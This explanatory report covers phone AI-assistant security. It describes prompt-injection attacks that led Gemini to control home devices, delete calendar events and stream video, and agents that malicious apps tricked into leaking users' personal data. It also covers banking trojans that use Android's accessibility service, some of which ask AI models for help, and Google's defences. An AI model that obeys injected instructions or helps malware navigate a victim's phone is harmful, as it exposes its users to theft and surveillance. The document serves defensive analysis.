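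### Calendar invitations that misdirected Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) tested prompt injection on three Google assistants in daily use: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app, and Google Assistant running on Gemini. The researchers put the injected text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. An attacker needed only the victim's email address, and the victim only had to ask the assistant something ordinary, such as what was in the calendar that week. The researchers ran all the tests on their own accounts, phones and home devices.

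Gemini had a main model that planned the work and passed parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and the phone's own functions. Google had limited what these agents could do to one another. Only the main model could start an agent, and each agent's working context stayed private. But the main model had to read the agents' answers, and an answer about the week's events includes whatever the senders wrote in their invitations. The stranger's text therefore reached the main model even though the isolation between agents held.

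Nassi and colleagues list 14 outcomes in five classes. They demonstrated 11 of them. They argue that two more, phishing and a self-spreading email worm, are extensions of what they demonstrated, and they take the last, disinformation planted in Gemini's long-term memory, from another researcher's work. The table lists the five classes and the check that each one passed.

| Outcome | Check that passed | Why it was correct by its own rules |
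|---|---|---|
| Gemini read out abuse, or urged the user to invest in a project | Gemini's access to the calendar | The user had connected the calendar and asked about it; no permission covers what an assistant tells its user |
| False information entered Gemini's saved memory | Gemini's right to keep notes about its user | The assistant wrote to its own store |
| Gemini deleted or added calendar events | Gemini's right to edit the calendar | An assistant that reschedules meetings needs this right, which also covers deleting them |
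| Gemini opened windows, turned on a boiler and switched lights | The connection between Gemini and the user's home devices | The command came from the assistant that the user had connected |
| Gemini opened a browser or Zoom, which led to a download, a location fix, leaked emails and meetings, or live video of the user | Android's rules for opening links, and the permissions of the app that opened | Apps may ask Android to open a link; the browser already had internet access and Zoom already had the camera |

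Only the last row depends mainly on Android's own permissions. In the other rows, the grants belong to the user's Google account and its connected services, but they work on the same principle. The last class affected only Android because it relied on Gemini's ability to launch other apps there.

The researchers estimated the phone's location from the internet address that any website receives from a visitor, so turning off Android's location permission would have made no difference. In the Zoom case, the user had allowed the camera for meetings, and that permission covered this meeting even though the user had never decided to join it.

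To rate the risks, the researchers adapted a method from a security standard for cars. They took a threat's impact from its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, covering the attacker's equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, prior knowledge and preparation time, and how much the victim has to do. Going by their description, nearly every outcome scores

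L = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which is above their threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". They rated four outcomes critical: the video stream, the open windows, the leaked emails and the worm. Phishing and leaked meetings were very high, and the abuse, the boiler, the lights and the location fix were high. The paper gives the proportion rated high or above as 73%, but its own list has ten out of 14, which is 71%.

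They reported all this to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes, and the researchers agreed. Its published response called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them, but credited the researchers with speeding up its work. Google began asking users to confirm a wider range of sensitive operations, including device control and actions that cross between apps. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed classifiers that look for malicious instructions in content before Gemini uses it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) also describes reminders around the content that tell the model to keep to the user's task, and notices that tell users when Google has blocked something.

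Google reran the original attacks and many variations and reported that the defences held, without publishing success rates. The researchers' own figure for the remaining risk is an estimate. They assumed that an attacker facing their full set of recommended defences would need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. That gives

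L = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

and brings the six worst outcomes down to medium. But their "unlikely" band ends at 1.2. If any one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and all six outcomes would go back to high.

### When the malicious party is an app on the phone

The attackers who targeted Gemini sent their text from outside, but in *Who Asked for My Data?*, by Wu and colleagues, the attacker is the developer of an app that the user has installed and wants help with. For example, when the user asks an agent to check the status of a request in that app, the app presents unrelated personal data as necessary for the task.

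The researchers prepared 83 scenarios across 11 kinds of data, including contacts, photos, health records and the private contents of other apps. They ran the scenarios with nine agents, each using five models in turn: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek V4. The tests used invented data on a Pixel, an iPhone and a Huawei phone. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent went beyond the user's task and the malicious app received the chosen data.

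This happened in 13,835 of 14,650 runs, or 94.4%. The rate varied little by platform, at 94.0% on Android, 94.4% on iOS and 96.0% on HarmonyOS. Four of the models had rates between 96% and 99%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest at 81.8%.

The data moved in three ways, all of which the phone's rules allowed. In some scenarios, the agent read data in one app and typed it into the malicious app. This did not breach the sandbox, because the malicious app never opened the other app's files. In others, the agent used the ordinary share function, where the system treats the choice of a recipient as consent. Both developers had agreed to sharing by building it into their apps, but the user had not. In the rest, the agent gave the malicious app permission to read the data directly, and the system correctly allowed this.

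The attacker failed in 815 runs, 458 of them because the agent got stuck or ran out of steps. The agent refused or cancelled the operation in only 357, or 2.4% of all runs.

These figures do not show the rate for a commercial assistant. The nine agents did not include Gemini or Siri as Google and Apple ship them, and Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku are their makers' lighter models. The user also had to have the malicious app already, although ordinary scanning might not have caught it. The researchers submitted all 83 app packages to security scanners, including VirusTotal, and none were flagged, but they did not submit the apps to Google's or Apple's store review.

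Wu and colleagues then tested several defences on one agent with all five models. The table gives the attacker's success rate for each way of obtaining the data.

| Defence | Retyping | Sharing | Granting permission | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| The user's request forbids new permissions and data from other apps | 76.4% | 73.3% | 14.7% | 50.1% |
| Standing instructions explain privacy principles | 91.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
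| Both of these | 67.3% | 71.9% | 20.0% | 49.4% |
| A check that each action fits the user's task | 94.5% | 93.3% | 44.1% | 73.5% |
| A check on which data flows the task allows | 80.0% | 81.5% | 44.1% | 65.8% |

General principles barely reduced the attacker's success, while a specific prohibition roughly halved it. Most of that reduction came from permission grants. An agent can learn to stop at a permission dialog because the dialog is easy to recognise. But retyping a phone number into a form resembles much of the legitimate work an assistant does, and the check on whether actions fit the task prevented no cases of it.

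Apps that hold sensitive data can also hide their screens from capture. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Luna and all nine agents, hiding screens reduced the attacker's success rate from 98.5% to 54.0%. It worked completely on HarmonyOS, partly on Android and not at all on iOS, because some agents could obtain the same content another way. Where it works, it also prevents the assistant from reading the page when the user wants it to.

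### Who is calling, and why

Roughly speaking, phone permissions check who is calling but not why. However, they check the caller less well than this suggests, and they do take some account of the reason for the call.

Android often doesn't tell a receiving app who called it. Even knowing the caller may not help, as in the attacks on Google's assistants, where the commands really did come from Gemini. Google Calendar lets users choose whether to see invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they reply. Nassi and colleagues point out that these settings wouldn't stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who are among the people most likely to want somebody's location.

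The phone has always had indirect evidence of purpose in the user's actions, such as choosing one contact in a system picker. Google is still adding requirements of this sort. When an app shares a file today, Android automatically lets the receiving app read and write it. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, Android 18 will stop doing this, and the sending app will have to grant access explicitly.

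That change makes accidental grants between apps less likely, but an assistant that picks "share" and chooses the recipient will still produce a valid grant. The phone checks whether a caller may use something, but relies on the person tapping the screen to consider why. When an assistant does the tapping, it's possible that nobody will consider the reason.

### How far the defences go

Permissions need not do everything if caller checks, confirmation and better models can cover the rest. Caller checks work for the problem Felt and colleagues described, in which one app borrows another's permission. They would also let a bank refuse requests from an assistant that identified itself. But they can't stop a calendar invitation from misleading an assistant, because whoever wrote the invitation makes no call to check.

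Confirmation is more promising, especially where the harmful action is out of place. A user who has just asked about Tuesday's meetings will probably say no to a question about opening the windows. Confirmation should work less well against the apps Wu and colleagues studied, where the extra step looks like part of the task. Wu and colleagues recommend that any wider access require a confirmation that the agent cannot give on the user's behalf. Some outcomes, such as the abuse that Gemini read aloud, involve no separate action to confirm.

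Nassi and colleagues propose stricter versions. One would require the user's approval before an assistant that has read outside content starts another agent. Under the other, the system would work out what the assistant would do with and without the outside content, and ask the user if the two differ. Either rule would have caught the window and boiler attacks, but it would also interrupt the airport trip every time, since the terminal comes from an airline's email and the assistant can't book the right car without it. That might be acceptable, because it amounts to about one question per errand, which is near the number of prompts that people could plausibly read.

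The evidence on better models is thinner than it should be. Gavish (2026) reports in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that training on synthetic attacks has made Gemini "significantly more adept" at ignoring injected instructions. Google tests each defence by attacking its products with the defence on and off, but the article doesn't include the results. Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, also writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

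The cross-app study is an outside test of a recent Gemini model, though not of Google's finished product. With no added defence, Gemini 3.7 Flash leaked the data in 77% of the 83 defence-test runs, compared with at least 98% for the other four models. With restrictions in both the user's request and the standing instructions, it leaked the data in 13 of 83 runs (15.7%). The researchers think stronger safety training may explain Gemini's lower rate, but they didn't test that.

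For an ordinary software fault, stopping five attempts in six would be a considerable improvement. An attacker who can send invitations for nothing can keep trying, however. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts works would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.157 and five attempts, that comes to about 57%. The true figure could be much lower because real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists an attack once may well resist it again. Still, the risk from repeated attempts explains why Google also uses fixed rules, which Gavish lists as user confirmation, link sanitization and limits on chaining tools. A central policy engine controls these rules, and Google can change them quickly without retraining a model. A rule that a person must approve opening a window works as well for the fiftieth invitation as for the first, provided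 the person still reads the confirmation request.

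## Banking malware that uses Android's accessibility service

A confirmation request protects the user only if software can't answer it. On Android, an app can read most of the screen and press most of its buttons once the user has turned on the app's accessibility service. Criminals have used this access for years to empty bank accounts, and an assistant that operates other apps through their screens can use the same kind of access.

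### What the service can do

Accessibility services can help people with disabilities and anyone who temporarily can't use their phone fully, such as a driver, according to Android Developers' *Create your own accessibility service (Views)*. Google makes TalkBack, which reads the screen aloud to blind users, and other developers can write their own services.

An enabled service runs in the background, and Android notifies it of events such as a button press. According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityService*, a service can also request the contents of the current window, which Android supplies as a tree of the items on the screen. This tree is often more useful to a program than a picture because it gives the text and position of each button. The service can also take screenshots, tap, swipe, enter text, go back or home, lock the screen and draw its own windows over other apps. Android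 imposes some limits, such as blocking screenshots of windows that an app has marked as secure.

The developer declares which of these powers the service needs. Android Developers lists separate entries for reading windows, performing gestures and intercepting key presses, but the user can't accept one and refuse another. The settings have one switch for the whole service, and turning it on brings up a warning that the user must accept. The developer also decides whether to limit the service to events from particular apps.

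Android uses a single switch because a screen reader has to work in whatever app its user opens, including apps that don't exist yet. If Android asked for permission in each app, a blind user would have to read the request before the screen reader had permission to work there. The design suits someone who depends on the service all day, but it gives far too much access to a program that only needs to press four buttons in a ride app.

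### Why iPhone apps have no equivalent

Apple builds the iPhone's main accessibility tools itself. VoiceOver reads the screen aloud, and Switch Control and Voice Control let people operate the phone without the usual touch gestures. These tools can work across all apps because they are part of iOS. Outside developers can make their own apps work well with VoiceOver, but iOS has no setting that lets their apps read and tap in other apps. The sandbox blocks direct access, and Apple keeps the necessary entitlements for its own software. An iPhone app can record the whole screen if the user starts a broadcast, but it gets only the pictures and can't tap anything.

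This leaves disabled people with fewer choices. A blind iPhone user who dislikes VoiceOver can't install a different screen reader, while an Android user can. The restriction also keeps outside companies from selling an iPhone assistant that works by ordinary screen automation.

Criminals can still attack iPhones, but they need a different method. *Silent takeover*, a December 2026 report by the Slovak security company ESET, describes a new Android trojan (malware that poses as a legitimate app) called TZRat. ESET found a possible overlap between TZRat's servers and those of DarkSword, a tool that breaks into iPhones through a series of flaws in iOS. On Android, the attackers could start by asking the victim to change a setting.

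### Cloak and Dagger

In *Cloak and Dagger* (2017), Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues showed that an attacker might not need to ask openly for accessibility access. They combined the accessibility service with a second Android permission, which lets an app draw windows over other apps. An app with both can control what the user sees and does. An attack that uses only one tends to be noticeable, because an app that can only draw over others can show a false screen but can't respond properly to what the user does, and an app that can only tap can't hide the results.

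The researchers asked 20 people to try an app and then log in to Facebook with a test account. The app tricked them into enabling its accessibility service, secretly installed a second app with every permission, and stole the password. None of the 20 suspected anything, and none could identify anything unusual even after the researchers revealed that the app was malicious.

At the time, Google's Play store automatically granted permission to draw over other apps without asking the user. The attacks also got around three protections. Users had to enable accessibility by hand, Android was supposed to detect when another window covered the "OK" button, and it withheld the contents of password fields from accessibility services.

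The researchers also checked 4,455 top apps in the Play store and found 24 that used the accessibility service. Most were security tools such as password managers and antivirus apps, and none was purely for people with disabilities. So developers were using the service as a general way to interact with other apps long before phones had language models.

Google acknowledged the problems but had no complete fix when the paper came out. Android 8, released later that year, stopped apps from drawing over parts of the system's own interface, as PhoneArena's *Android O breaks apps like Twilight and Status* explains. It also began notifying users when an app was drawing over others. Google was still adding protection to individual system screens several versions later. Fratantonio and colleagues had proposed a broader fix, in which developers would label sensitive buttons and Android would restrict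 both permissions whenever one was on the screen. A bank could have used this to protect its "confirm transfer" button from legitimate assistants as well as malware.

### Getting the victim to turn it on

Recent malware mostly relies on persuading users to turn on its accessibility service. *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (2025), by the Dutch security company ThreatFabric, describes Herodotus, a trojan that its developer advertised for rent while still working on it. ThreatFabric found campaigns in Italy, where the app was named "Safe Bank", and in Brazil, where it was disguised as a payment company's security module. Victims installed the app from outside the Play Store. It then opened the accessibility settings and prompted them to turn on its service.

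The pretexts vary. RatHat, a trojan that the mobile security company Zimperium analysed in September 2026, poses as a streaming app or a browser. Arntz (2026) reports in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* that it claims there is a "network restriction" or offers money. Police in Taiwan found a trojan that arrived through a fake app for watching short dramas and kept showing tutorial screens about turning on accessibility (*An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft*, 2026). Criminals can also rent Oblivion, a kit that includes close copies of Google Play's update page and Android's accessibility settings (Zimperium, *Extended Rapid Response*, 2026).

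PlayPraetor, which the fraud-prevention company Cleafy investigated in June 2025, reached its victims through fake Google Play pages. Security Affairs' *PlayPraetor Android RAT expands rapidly across Spanish and French-speaking regions* reports more than 16,000 fake addresses.

Installing apps only from the official Play store reduces the risk of malware but doesn't eliminate it. ThreatFabric's *Anatsa Targets North America; Uses Proven Mobile Campaign Process* (2025) reports that the Anatsa trojan was spreading through the Play store in at least its third campaign against bank customers in the United States and Canada. According to The Record, such campaigns usually begin when a developer uploads an ordinary app, such as a PDF reader, which works normally until thousands of people have downloaded it. An update then installs Anatsa as a separate app, so a review of the first version would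 not have found the malware.

### What the malware does with it

Once the victim has enabled the service, the malware can give itself more permissions, because Android accepts its taps as the user's own answers. Herodotus covers the display with a fake loading screen while it does this. The Taiwanese trojan gives itself access to text messages and the right to administer the device.

When the victim opens a bank app on Herodotus's list, the malware covers it with an imitation login page. The victim types the password into that page, so Android can't protect it by hiding what is typed in the real app's password field. The malware also reads the one-time codes that banks send by text. A criminal can then operate the phone remotely, open the real bank app and fill in a transfer. Meanwhile, the victim may see a message in Italian asking them to wait while the bank verifies their details.

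Banks judge a transfer partly by the device, the network address and the customer's usual behaviour, so criminals run the fraud from the victim's own phone. IntelFusions' *Android trojan runs the fraud from your own phone* (2026) explains that the trojan ToxicPanda 2.0 passes these checks because the transfer comes from the customer's phone. Arntz's *Android malware creates a hidden copy of your banking app* (2026) reports that another trojan, Gigabud, runs a copy of the bank app in a separate work profile to help hide the fraud.

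Banks can also look for typing that is too fast or too regular for a person. Herodotus therefore adds random pauses between characters. ThreatFabric expects this to fool simple checks of typing speed, but not systems that have learned how a particular customer types.

Some banks have their apps look for malware on the phone. In February 2024, retail banks in Hong Kong began restricting their apps on phones that had suspicious apps installed. By October they had reported no new cases of malware manipulating a bank app, compared with more than 30 in 2023. The result is impressive but covers only eight months. Zimperium's *Extended Rapid Response* (2025) listed Hong Kong among the places where PlayPraetor was common. The restrictions may still have worked, since an infected phone doesn't always lead to a theft.

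### How many people it has reached

Published figures measure different things, and some can suggest more harm than occurred. ThreatFabric counted more than 50,000 downloads of Anatsa between 24 and 30 June 2025, when it ranked third among free tools in the American Play store (The Daily Hodl, 2025). That count doesn't show how many bank accounts were robbed, or even how many phones attackers controlled, because the victim still has to enable the accessibility service after the download.

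Cleafy reported more than 11,000 devices infected with PlayPraetor in under three months, a figure closer to a count of victims. Over 12 weeks, that averages about 900 a week. Zimperium's summary gives a rate of about 2,000 new infections a week, so the campaign was probably accelerating. The summary also places 58% of the victims in Europe.

Between September and 21 November 2026, the Taiwanese police's fraud hotline received more than 100 reports of unexplained bank transfers, with total losses of over NT$17.42 million, or roughly NT$170,000 per report. It isn't certain that the trojan caused all of these losses, because the police found it on only some victims' phones. In other cases, someone had logged in to the account from an unknown device.

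ThreatFabric reported active Herodotus campaigns but did not give the number of victims. It also obtained fake login pages for banks in the United States, Turkey, Britain and Poland, which show where the criminals hoped to attack next. Lists of targets can make malware look more successful than it is. Zimperium's *Android Bankers* (2026) describes four campaigns that together targeted more than 800 apps, but a criminal can add an app to a list without stealing from anyone who uses it.

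### Malware that consults an AI model

In February 2026, ESET found PromptSpy, the first known Android malware to use a generative AI model while running. PromptSpy sends Google's Gemini a goal and a description of the current screen, and Gemini returns the next action. PromptSpy performs that action through the accessibility service and then sends Gemini a description of the new screen, in much the same loop that a phone assistant uses.

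PromptSpy used Gemini only to pin itself in the list of recent apps, so that neither the user nor the system would close it. The steps for pinning an app differ between phone makers, so a fixed script often fails. A person did the rest by remote control. ESET had not seen PromptSpy on any of the devices it monitors and thought it might be only a proof of concept, although a related website suggested that someone planned to use it in Argentina.

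RatHat uses AI more widely. Poireault (2026) reports in *New ‘RatHat’ Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data* that the malware queries a popular AI assistant to locate a named button, read a label, or decide whether to scroll. Zimperium didn't name the assistant, but a chart in its analysis suggests it is Gemini. Arntz also describes a form of "semi-autonomous device control". Neither Poireault nor Arntz gives a number of victims.

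Each of RatHat's queries is harmless by itself, so the AI provider would have trouble refusing them. A legitimate automation tool also needs to locate the "Next" button. Better safety training might help if the queries showed that pressing the button was part of a theft, but the malware doesn't have to include that information.

AI makes this kind of malware easier to adapt, but the malware's power comes from the accessibility service. TZRat, which ESET detected in Romania and the United Arab Emirates, does not use an AI model. It navigates the settings using a built-in list of phrases in 38 languages. Writing such a list is tedious, and a model can replace much of that work. Arntz adds that a route through the settings chosen by AI varies from phone to phone, which makes it harder for security software to recognise.

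Criminals also use AI to analyze stolen data. *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that the operators of one trojan use Grok, xAI's chatbot, to find security codes in victims' messages. These uses are still modest, but current models can carry out much longer tasks, so malware developers will probably use them for more of the work.

### A trojan and an assistant side by side

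Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) calls many banking trojans "little more than accessibility API wrappers with criminal intent". An AI assistant built on the same service could work in much the same way, differing mainly in its use of a language model and its benign purpose. The documentation of one phone-automation project, hosted by Mintlify, describes functions for tapping, swiping, typing and extracting all the text on a screen. Like the trojans, the project needs the user to turn on accessibility in the settings.

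The table compares what trojans have done with what an assistant might do for its user.

| Capability | Accessibility trojan | Useful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the screen | Records passwords, messages and security codes | Finds the flight time in an email, and sees whatever else is on the page |
| Tapping | Accepts permission requests and opens the bank app | Opens the ride app and chooses a car |
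| Typing | Enters a criminal's account number, sometimes with pauses to look human | Enters the airport terminal |
| Working unseen | Hides its actions behind a fake loading screen | Works in the background while the user does something else |
| Acting in bank apps | Sends the victim's money to a criminal | Pays a bill that the user asked it to pay |

The capabilities are nearly the same in every row. The important differences are who controls the program, what they want, and what stops them from going further.

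Android can identify which app's accessibility service is enabled, but not who is directing that service's taps. A criminal usually controls a trojan's taps remotely. The user should control an assistant's taps, but after a prompt injection an attacker may control them instead.

A bank may also be unable to tell whether the user or a thief requested a payment, because both requests can come from the same phone, through the same app, with the same taps. An assistant acting for the user may even look more suspicious than malware, since it has no reason to slow its typing to human speed. If banks block every automated payment, they will stop some thefts but also refuse customers who knowingly asked an assistant to pay, including people who can't easily use the screen.

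Limiting what apps can do through the accessibility service is a more promising way to distinguish assistants from malware. An assistant has no need to pose as Chrome, cover the "uninstall" button or secretly grant itself access to text messages. Android could forbid much of this without making it harder for an assistant to arrange a trip to the airport. But a rule against black screens would prevent blind people from blanking the display, which they sometimes do so that strangers can't read it.

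Even a well-behaved assistant would keep its access to nearly every app after the airport trip, because the accessibility switch stays on until the user or the assistant turns it off.

Popular assistants that depend on this switch would also make it easier for attackers to trick people into turning it on. The Taiwanese police tell people not to follow someone else's instructions to turn on accessibility for an app of unknown origin. That advice works best while few people have another reason to open that settings page. If millions of people turn on the service to book rides and pay bills, a fake assistant with a tutorial asking them to do the same will look normal.

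## Google's limits on the accessibility service

Since 2017, Google has tried to keep criminals from using the accessibility service without breaking the many harmless apps that use it. Some of its limits are Google Play rules, which Google enforces by rejecting or removing apps. Others are part of Android and can also stop apps that were never in the store.

### From a warning to a declaration

In November 2017, Google gave developers 30 days to explain how their use of the accessibility service helped disabled people, as Android Authority's *Google Play may lose some popular apps* (2017) reports. Otherwise, they had to stop using the service or risk having their apps removed from the Play Store. In the warning email, which Wccftech's *Google To Discard Apps That Use Accessibility Services* reprints, Google also threatened to close the accounts of serious or repeat offenders.

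The plan lasted less than a month. *Google's Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services* (2017), a blog post from that November, complained that Google hadn't defined "disabilities". Within days, Google gave a reprieve to LastPass, a password manager that used the service to fill in login forms. In December, Google suspended the deadline while it considered "responsible and innovative uses", according to an email published by Android Police (2017). Engadget's *Google pauses crackdown on apps that use accessibility features* (2017) described this as a pause of another month, but Heise's *Android 17* reported in March 2026 that Google had apparently never carried out the threat.

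Google tried again to limit use of the service in 2021. By then Android had other ways to provide many of the features for which developers had used it, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. Since 3 November 2021, under the rule in Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, a developer whose app targets Android 12 or later has had to declare why the app uses the service and get approval from Google Play.

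The 2021 rule also defined an accessibility tool as an app whose primary purpose is to support people with disabilities, such as a screen reader, a Braille system, or a way to control the phone by switch or voice. Most of Google's later limits depend on that definition. Google says that assistants, automation tools, password managers, antivirus software and launchers (apps that replace the home screen) don't qualify. This excludes a general voice assistant even if it sometimes helps people who have trouble using their hands.

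Apps that didn't qualify could still use the service if they showed a separate notice inside the app explaining what data they read and why, got the user's agreement, and sent Google a video of the process. These requirements gave honest developers a reason to reconsider whether they needed the service, but an app that passed got the same powers as before. A criminal could also lie on the form, or submit a harmless app first and add the malware later, as the people behind Anatsa did.

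### Blocks built into Android

Android 13, released in 2022, introduced restricted settings, which stop users from directly switching on the accessibility service of an app they installed from a downloaded file. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) lists this block among Google's measures against abuse. Users can lift the restriction on the app's settings page, so it slows trojans down but doesn't stop those that guide their victims through the extra steps.

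In 2025, Google added a block aimed at telephone scams. According to Google, Android won't let users grant an app accessibility access during a call with someone who isn't in their contacts. The block doesn't protect a victim who is following instructions on a website.

App developers can also mark part of a screen as sensitive, using a flag in Android 16 that Manuel and Clifford (2025) describe in *Enhancing Android security*. An accessibility service that isn't declared as an accessibility tool can't read that part or press anything in it. Apps that already used an older defence against deceptive overlays got the new protection automatically. Revolut, a financial app, had built its own protection against this kind of malware and said it would gradually switch to Google's.

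This flag is close to the fix that Fratantonio and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it is the only one of Google's limits that reduces the access itself. It also lets an app's developer refuse access. For example, a ride company could hide its payment page from an independent assistant but leave it open to a blind customer's screen reader. But the flag can't distinguish a trojan from an assistant that the user trusts, so a company that uses it to block trojans also blocks the assistant.

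The flag has other gaps. It doesn't stop a trojan from covering a bank's login page with an imitation. A trojan could also falsely declare itself an accessibility tool. Manuel and Clifford write that Google Play rejects such apps and that Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, blocks them on users' phones, so the protection depends on Google detecting the false declaration. The flag also protects only apps whose developers opt in. *How Android’s UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility*, an older study of the 1,100 most downloaded Play apps, found that 99.25% were vulnerable to snooping by an enabled service, although developers could have added some protection themselves. More developers may use the flag because it takes only one line of code.

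### Advanced Protection

Advanced Protection, which Google launched with Android 16 in 2025, turns on a group of strict security settings with one switch. Google intended it for people such as journalists and elected officials, though anyone can use it. In Android 17, Advanced Protection also lets only verified accessibility tools use the accessibility service. Lee (2026) explains in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* that Google added this limit because apps that abuse the service "remain a primary vector" for fraud and scams.

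Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* describes a test of an early version with dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating bubble. With Advanced Protection on, the testers couldn't give dynamicSpot access to the service. Android also withdraws access from any such app that already has it. Heise adds that users can still install the apps and can turn Advanced Protection off from the message that explains the block. Heise considers password managers such as Bitwarden legitimate users of the service, but lists the automation app Tasker among those that use it for functions Google didn't intend.

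Advanced Protection sets the strongest of these limits, because it doesn't depend on a store reviewer or on the target app's developer. It also blocks apps from outside the Play Store and the phone's preloaded stores, according to Bayton's *What is Advanced Protection, and can it be managed?*. But it is off by default, and the people most likely to install a fake streaming app probably don't look for extra security settings.

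In December 2026, Google made the mode more convenient. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) announced a pause button that disables the protection for three hours before it resumes automatically, and a way for organisations to turn it on across the phones they manage. The pause should keep some people from abandoning the mode, but scammers could also ask victims to pause the protection.

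### The rule against autonomous apps

The limit that matters most for assistants is a store rule. Under Google's policy, developers can't request the service for an app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions". Google's *Policy announcement* (2025) introduced the rule on 30 October 2025, and it took effect on 28 January 2026. The announcement described the rule as a way to "clarify and reinforce" existing rules, but listed it under updated policies, separately from clarifications.

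Google justifies the rule on the grounds that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge or consent. The trojans do all of this, and a well-meant assistant can too, after a prompt injection or when it taps "Allow" to get past a dialog.

Google describes the exceptions to the ban in its accompanying guidance for developers, not in the policy itself. Verified accessibility tools may act autonomously if this serves their core purpose of assisting people with disabilities. Any app may use automation that follows a "static, human-defined script", such as one that performs action Y whenever trigger X occurs. All automation must have a narrow purpose that the user can easily understand.

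A developer could argue that the rule doesn't cover an assistant that waits for a request, because the rule joins its three verbs with "and" and such an assistant doesn't initiate anything. But one request from the user sets off many steps that the assistant does initiate, and arranging a trip across three apps is hardly a narrow purpose. A developer who built a business on that reading would be taking a large risk, since Google decides what the rule means and can remove the app.

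### Three apps under the rule

Google's rule would forbid an independent developer from offering an assistant on Google Play that uses the accessibility service for the airport trip, because the model plans the steps as it goes. The assistant would not qualify as an accessibility tool either, since Google's definition excludes assistants by name. The rule applies even if the user asked for the ride and the ride company would welcome the booking. The developer could probably still offer a version that reads the screen and tells the user what to press next, with the required notice and declaration, but it would be much less useful, particularly to someone who is driving.

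A screen reader with AI features could book the same car in the same way. If Google has verified it as an accessibility tool, it may plan and act for a blind user, because helping the user through an awkward ride app is part of a screen reader's purpose. Its developer would find it harder to justify a feature that reorganised the user's calendar overnight, unless the feature clearly served disabled users. The exemption depends on the app's purpose, not on how well it resists attack. A screen reader with a language model can be just as vulnerable to prompt injection as a general assistant.

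An automation app may keep running fixed rules such as "When my phone connects to the car, open the map." If the developer adds a model that looks at the screen and chooses the next button, the behaviour no longer follows a static script. A harder case is a user who asks a language model to write a script once, reads it through, and then runs it unchanged every morning. The script is static and a person approved it, but it is unclear whether a person "defined" it. Google would do well to allow this, because the user can check every step before the script runs, which isn't possible when a model chooses the steps as it goes.

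In all three cases, an app that Google allows still gets its access through the same all-or-nothing switch.

### Apps that never pass through the store

Google Play's rules don't cover apps that users get from a website or another store. The table shows which limits still apply to them.

| Limit | App from Google Play | App from elsewhere | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and notice (2021) | Applies | Doesn't apply | Google's approval |
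| Restricted settings | Doesn't normally apply | Applies to downloaded files | The user, in the settings |
| Block during calls with non-contacts | Applies | Applies | The end of the call |
| Hidden screens | Applies, if the target app opts in | Applies, if the target app opts in | Verified status as an accessibility tool |
| Ban on autonomous action (2026) | Applies | Doesn't apply | Verified status as an accessibility tool |
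| Advanced Protection in Android 17 | Applies, if turned on | Applies, if turned on | The user, by pausing it or turning it off |

The independent developer could therefore publish the forbidden assistant on a website. Users would have to install it from there and bypass restricted settings, which police and banks tell them not to do for a stranger's app.

Google is also starting to require developers outside its store to identify themselves. According to Google, since 30 September 2026, certified Android phones install apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand only if the developer is verified. This makes it harder for a criminal to return under a new name after Google blocks an app. The requirement doesn't extend the ban on autonomous action to those stores, because it covers only the developer's identity.

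### Whether infections have fallen

No published figures show that any of these limits reduced infections. Google kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps out of the Play Store in 2025, according to Android Authority, and blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps that year, according to daily.dev's summary of Google's own review. These figures cover every kind of bad app, and they count blocks rather than infections. A rise in blocks could mean that the defences improved or that criminals tried more often.

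The malware reports don't suggest that abuse of the accessibility service has collapsed. RatHat and TZRat, which both use the service, became public well after January 2026. In October 2026, eight months after the ban took effect, Lee described the service as a primary route for fraud. This doesn't prove that the limits failed, since there might have been more infections without them. The closest thing to a measured success is the fall in cases in Hong Kong, but that followed restrictions by the banks.

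Google could help settle the question by publishing infection rates for similar phones with and without Advanced Protection. But people who turn it on are probably more careful already, so a simple comparison would make it look more effective than it is.

### Security measure or closed door

Supporters of the January rule can argue that it closes a route that malware uses. It gives Google's reviewers a clear reason to reject an app that hands control of the phone to a model, without proving that the developer is malicious. It also keeps popular assistants from making the accessibility switch seem normal to turn on, which may be the larger benefit.

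The rule adds little direct protection against criminals, though, because the developers who will obey it are those with a business to lose. Google Play already banned malware, and most of the trojans come from outside the store.

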